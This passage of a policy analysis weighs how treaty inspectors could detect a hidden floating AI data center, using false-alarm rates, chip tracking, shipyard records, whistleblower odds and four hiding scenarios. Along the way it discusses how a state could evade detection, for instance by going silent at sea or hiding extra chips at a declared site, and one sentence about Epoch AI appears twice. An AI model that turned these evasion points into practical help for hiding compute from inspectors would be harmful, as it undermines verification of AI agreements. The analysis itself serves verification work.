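A second test with the same error rate would cut the 300 innocent suspects to 3, and a third would probably leave none. But real tests also miss some targets. If each test had an 80% chance of flagging the compute ship, inspectors who required three positive results would miss it 49% of the time (1 − 0.8³).

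The calculation also assumes that the tests make unrelated mistakes. Suppose 30 of the 300 innocent suspects are floating power plants and drilling ships. They burn a lot of fuel without moving, so a test for hot exhausts and a test for fuel deliveries would both flag them. After the second test, about 33 innocent suspects would remain instead of 3. Clearing the power plants and drilling ships would take a different kind of evidence, such as a contract to sell electricity or a drilling license.

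Repeating a test can increase the number of innocent ships flagged. If a new random 1% of innocent ships failed each month, inspectors would flag about 1,750 different ones over six months. If the same ships failed every time, the total would stay at 300, and inspectors could clear them once and keep a list.

Inspectors could also start with ships that had stayed in one place for three months. If 600 of the 30,000 ships had done so, a test with a 1% false alarm rate would wrongly flag only about 6 of them. This approach would miss a compute ship that kept moving.

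The false alarms matter less if suspect ships are cheap to check. Port officials already inspect merchant ships routinely, so they could check several hundred as the ships came into port. Sending patrol vessels to 300 ships at sea would be far more expensive, and inspectors would have no legal right to board most of them. There may also be no compute ship at all, in which case every boarding would be unnecessary and would lose the inspectors goodwill.

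### Should inspectors rely on images or on chips and people?

Scher and Thiergart calculate that a site with 5,000 H100s needs about 6 MW, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, and think a state could hide many such sites. Searching for data centers also turns up mostly irrelevant ones, since more than 80% of data-center electricity goes to work other than AI. They favor tracking chips, since fewer than 20 factories are needed to make the world's AI chips, but they would also monitor data centers.

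Baker and colleagues give satellite images and supplier records only a supporting role, because a violator could evade both even if inspectors used them well. But they note that avoiding satellites can create witnesses. A state that put a data center underwater might have to hire one of the few companies experienced in such work, and that company's employees could talk.

Satellite images are also useful because they provide an independent check on an owner's claims. The Federation of American Scientists studied a data center in the United Arab Emirates and xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, and found that visible activity did not match the companies' announcements. Koopmanschap and Barten note that collecting such images requires no permission from the state under suspicion.

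These methods help with different steps in identifying a compute ship. Images can show where a ship is and where it goes, but rarely what it carries. Chip records can show that 10,000 chips are missing but not where they are, though a shipyard worker may know which ship contains them.

### Missing chips

Chip tracking could reveal a violation before the ship sails, if the violator needs new chips. But chips still get past today's controls. Epoch AI's *Chip smuggling* describes an American case in which prosecutors accuse Supermicro employees of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips to China. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 per H100, that would buy about 80,000 chips, enough to fill most of a 100 MW ship. Bloomberg's reporting suggests that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, has tens of thousands fewer chips in its Malaysian data centers than it imported.

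Those cases arose under export controls, and a treaty could require much closer tracking. In *Introducing Plan A*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposes an agreement between the United States and China and estimates that the two countries could find 98.5% of existing chips. If that share applied to the 20.2 million chips in Koopmanschap and Barten's count, about 300,000 would remain unfound, enough for three 100 MW ships or thirty 10 MW ones. In *Additional research for Plan A*, the group acknowledges substantial uncertainty and internal disagreement about covert projects.

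Scher and colleagues propose watching chip repair shops, smuggling networks and informal resale, because small purchases can add up to an unmonitored cluster. Even buying spare parts for a compute ship would leave records or involve sellers.

Tracking chips will also become more important relative to looking for power plants. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that chip performance per watt improves by a factor of about 1.6 each year. At that rate, a cluster with the capacity of today's 10 MW ship would need about 2.4 MW after three years. It would burn less fuel and release less heat, so most outward signs would weaken.

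### Shipyards, suppliers and crews

Inspectors have a chance of finding a converted ship that they would not have with a disguised warehouse, because the shipyard would have to install far more generating and cooling capacity than the ship needs to sail. A 100 MW ship would need at least twenty 5 MW engines, plus spares. The engine maker, the yard and the classification society would each know something about the order.

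*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) recommends monitoring purchases of equipment used to build data centers. For ships, inspectors could also compare orders for marine generators with the vessels that receive them. A buyer could plausibly claim that the generators were for a floating power plant, so inspectors would have to check whether the plant later supplied electricity to anyone. This method would work poorly in a naval yard, where a state can keep contracts secret and restrict access.

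Whistleblowers could provide evidence of a ship's cargo that satellites cannot. Baker and colleagues suggest anonymous reporting, financial rewards and regular in-person meetings between employees and inspectors. They note that many people usually work on a large AI model. Meta named 529 contributors to Llama 3, and OpenAI named 287 to GPT-4, not counting many of the people who built and maintained the data centers.

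A simple model shows why the number of people matters. If each of *N* people has an independent chance *q* of reporting the ship, the chance that at least one of them does so is:

1 − (1 − q)ᴺ

If each person has a 1% chance of blowing the whistle (*q* = 1%), a crew of 25 has a 22% chance of producing at least one whistleblower, and a crew of 65 has a 48% chance. If yard workers, suppliers and AI researchers bring the total to 300, the chance rises to 95%.

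These percentages are probably too high for a determined state. It could choose loyal people, watch their families and tell most yard workers that they were building a power ship. Baker and colleagues warn that a small, carefully vetted group could keep a secret, and that AI may reduce the number of people needed. A crew at sea also has few private ways to contact an inspector. Some members might talk after their contracts ended, but by then the ship could have finished its six months of work.

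The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher works, is more optimistic. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) argues that whistleblowers, chip registration and inspections would make a secret training network very unlikely to survive. But the paper considers a network of tens of thousands of small sites that technicians would have to visit for setup and maintenance. A compute ship puts all its chips in one hull with one crew, so many fewer people would need to know about it.

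The International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies, as Baker and colleagues note. A similar tip about a compute ship would greatly reduce the base-rate problem, because inspectors could point their satellites at one ship instead of screening 30,000.

### A silent ship on the high seas

For a 10 MW compute ship, detection is the step most likely to fail first, because civilian radar satellites seldom take wide images of the open ocean. A ship that kept its radar off and received only one or two fuel deliveries would give other sensors little to detect. It could plausibly escape public surveillance for six months, though it might not escape a major government's own satellites.

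If somebody detected the ship, its silence would draw attention. A sharp photograph might be enough to match the ship to a known hull, though matching the *New Konk* took at least ten months. Inspectors could also send an aircraft to read the ship's name.

A 100 MW ship would be much easier to detect, because satellites could probably measure the exhaust from ordinary diesel engines of that size. Identifying the ship would then be the first step at which a search is likely to fail. A nuclear-powered ship would have no such exhaust. Scher and Thiergart count at least 100 American naval reactors, each able to supply tens to low hundreds of megawatts.

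A foreign navy may board a ship if it has reasonable grounds to suspect that the ship has no nationality. A ship that showed no name or flag might give it those grounds, but failing to transmit on AIS is not enough by itself. A naval auxiliary would be immune from boarding.

### A ship that broadcasts its true position

In this case, detection and identification succeed at once, but confirmation is the first step to fail at both sizes. The best clue is high fuel use by a ship that barely moves.

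As it burned fuel between deliveries, the ship would slowly rise in the water without unloading anything. If a hull 100 meters long and 20 meters wide burned 5,000 tons of fuel in four months, it would rise by nearly 3 meters. Analysts could look for a change in the ship's reported draught or measure its shadow in high-resolution images. But crews often take on ballast water as a ship becomes lighter, so a steady draught would not rule the ship out.

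A 10 MW ship might pass for a cargo ship waiting for work, unless somebody compared its fuel deliveries with its movements. A 100 MW ship would be harder to disguise because it would burn about 77,000 tons of fuel in six months. Even if the operator claimed that the ship was a large tanker storing oil, they would have to explain why so much of the oil had disappeared. Inspectors who checked fuel records would probably suspect the larger ship within six months, but they would still not know for certain what was on board.

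Boarding would be easiest in a foreign port, where local authorities can inspect a commercial ship. On the high seas, inspectors would normally need the flag state's consent, which an agreement could require its members to give in advance. That would not cover a ship flagged to a state outside the agreement.

### A barge in the suspect state's own waters

Radar software often misses ships near piers and rocky shores, but daily photographs would probably show a large barge in a port. Inspectors might never learn the barge's name, but that matters less than it would at sea because the barge stays in place and they know which state controls the port. The first important step to fail is therefore confirming that it is a compute ship.

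A barge powered by a shore cable would emit little exhaust and need no regular fuel deliveries. At 10 MW, its heat and electricity use might not stand out from those of other port facilities. At 100 MW, it could warm slow-moving harbor water by about 2°C and would need a large electrical connection on land. Inspectors could use these signs to find the right barge, but a power station or factory might also explain them.

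This is probably the best of the three hiding places for an undeclared vessel. The state can keep foreign aircraft and patrol boats away, guard the quay and supply technicians from a nearby base. The ship does not have to withstand the open sea. However, putting the same chips in a warehouse behind the quay would be simpler, unless the state wanted to be able to move them.

Foreign inspectors have no right to enter the port without the state's permission, so the agreement would have to provide for challenge inspections, which let one party demand access to a suspicious site. MIRI includes them in its plan, but a state might refuse to open a naval base even if it had no chips there, because every navy has ordinary secrets to protect. Teague and colleagues argue that rejecting reasonable monitoring would itself arouse suspicion, but their argument is weaker for naval bases for the same reason.

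### A declared data center with extra chips

The owner of a declared floating data center has told inspectors where it is and what it does, but they still have to confirm how many chips it contains. Satellite images help little, because any such facility would be expected to have generators, cooling water and technicians. Epoch AI acknowledges in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that even a perfect analysis of a site from outside may not show who uses it or how much.

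Even a perfect external analysis of a site may not show who uses it or how much they use it, as Epoch AI acknowledges in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*.

Electricity use gives only a rough estimate of computing capacity. Depending on the type of chip, 10 MW of computing equipment could mean 7,000 or 12,000 H100-equivalents. Inspectors who knew the type could estimate capacity more accurately, but some error would remain. Unlike in the other cases, a larger vessel would make hiding easier here. If inspectors could not account for 5% of the capacity, that would be about 500 H100-equivalents at 10 MW and 5,000 at 100 MW. Scher and Thiergart think a site with about 5,000 H100-equivalents could contribute to a distributed training run.

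*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* lists three ways an owner might hide chips at a declared site, each with a remedy. The owner might keep them in areas that supposedly contain none, which video cameras could monitor. They might also use secret rooms, so inspectors would check the building's design. Finally, they might move chips during a visit, which inspectors could prevent by searching items that leave.

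Some of these checks are easier on a vessel because equipment can leave only by gangway, crane or boat, so a few cameras could cover the exits. Others are harder because a hull has many tanks and closed compartments, which inspectors would need to compare with the construction drawings, preferably while the yard was still building the vessel. They could lawfully board if the agreement gave them that right, which a state would normally have to accept when it declared the site.

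### The four cases compared

The table gives the most likely first failure in each case. These are judgments based on the evidence above, because nobody has tested inspectors against a real compute ship.

| Case | First failure at 10 MW | First failure at 100 MW | Most useful evidence | Could inspectors lawfully board? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent ship on the high seas | detection, because satellites seldom take wide images there | identification, because exhaust and fuel use make detection likely | radar images, exhaust, supply tankers | with flag-state consent or good reason to suspect it has no nationality; a naval auxiliary is immune |
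| Ship broadcasting truthfully | confirmation | confirmation, but fuel use should raise suspicion | fuel records, draught, crew members | in a foreign port if it is a commercial ship; at sea, normally only with flag-state consent |
| Barge in the suspect state's port or naval waters | confirmation | confirmation, though heat and power connections may give clues | informants, chip records, electricity records | only with the state's permission or under a treaty |
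| Declared floating data center with extra chips | confirmation of the number of chips | confirmation, with more chips inside the margin of error | chip counts, design checks, cameras, power meters | yes, if the agreement provides for inspections |
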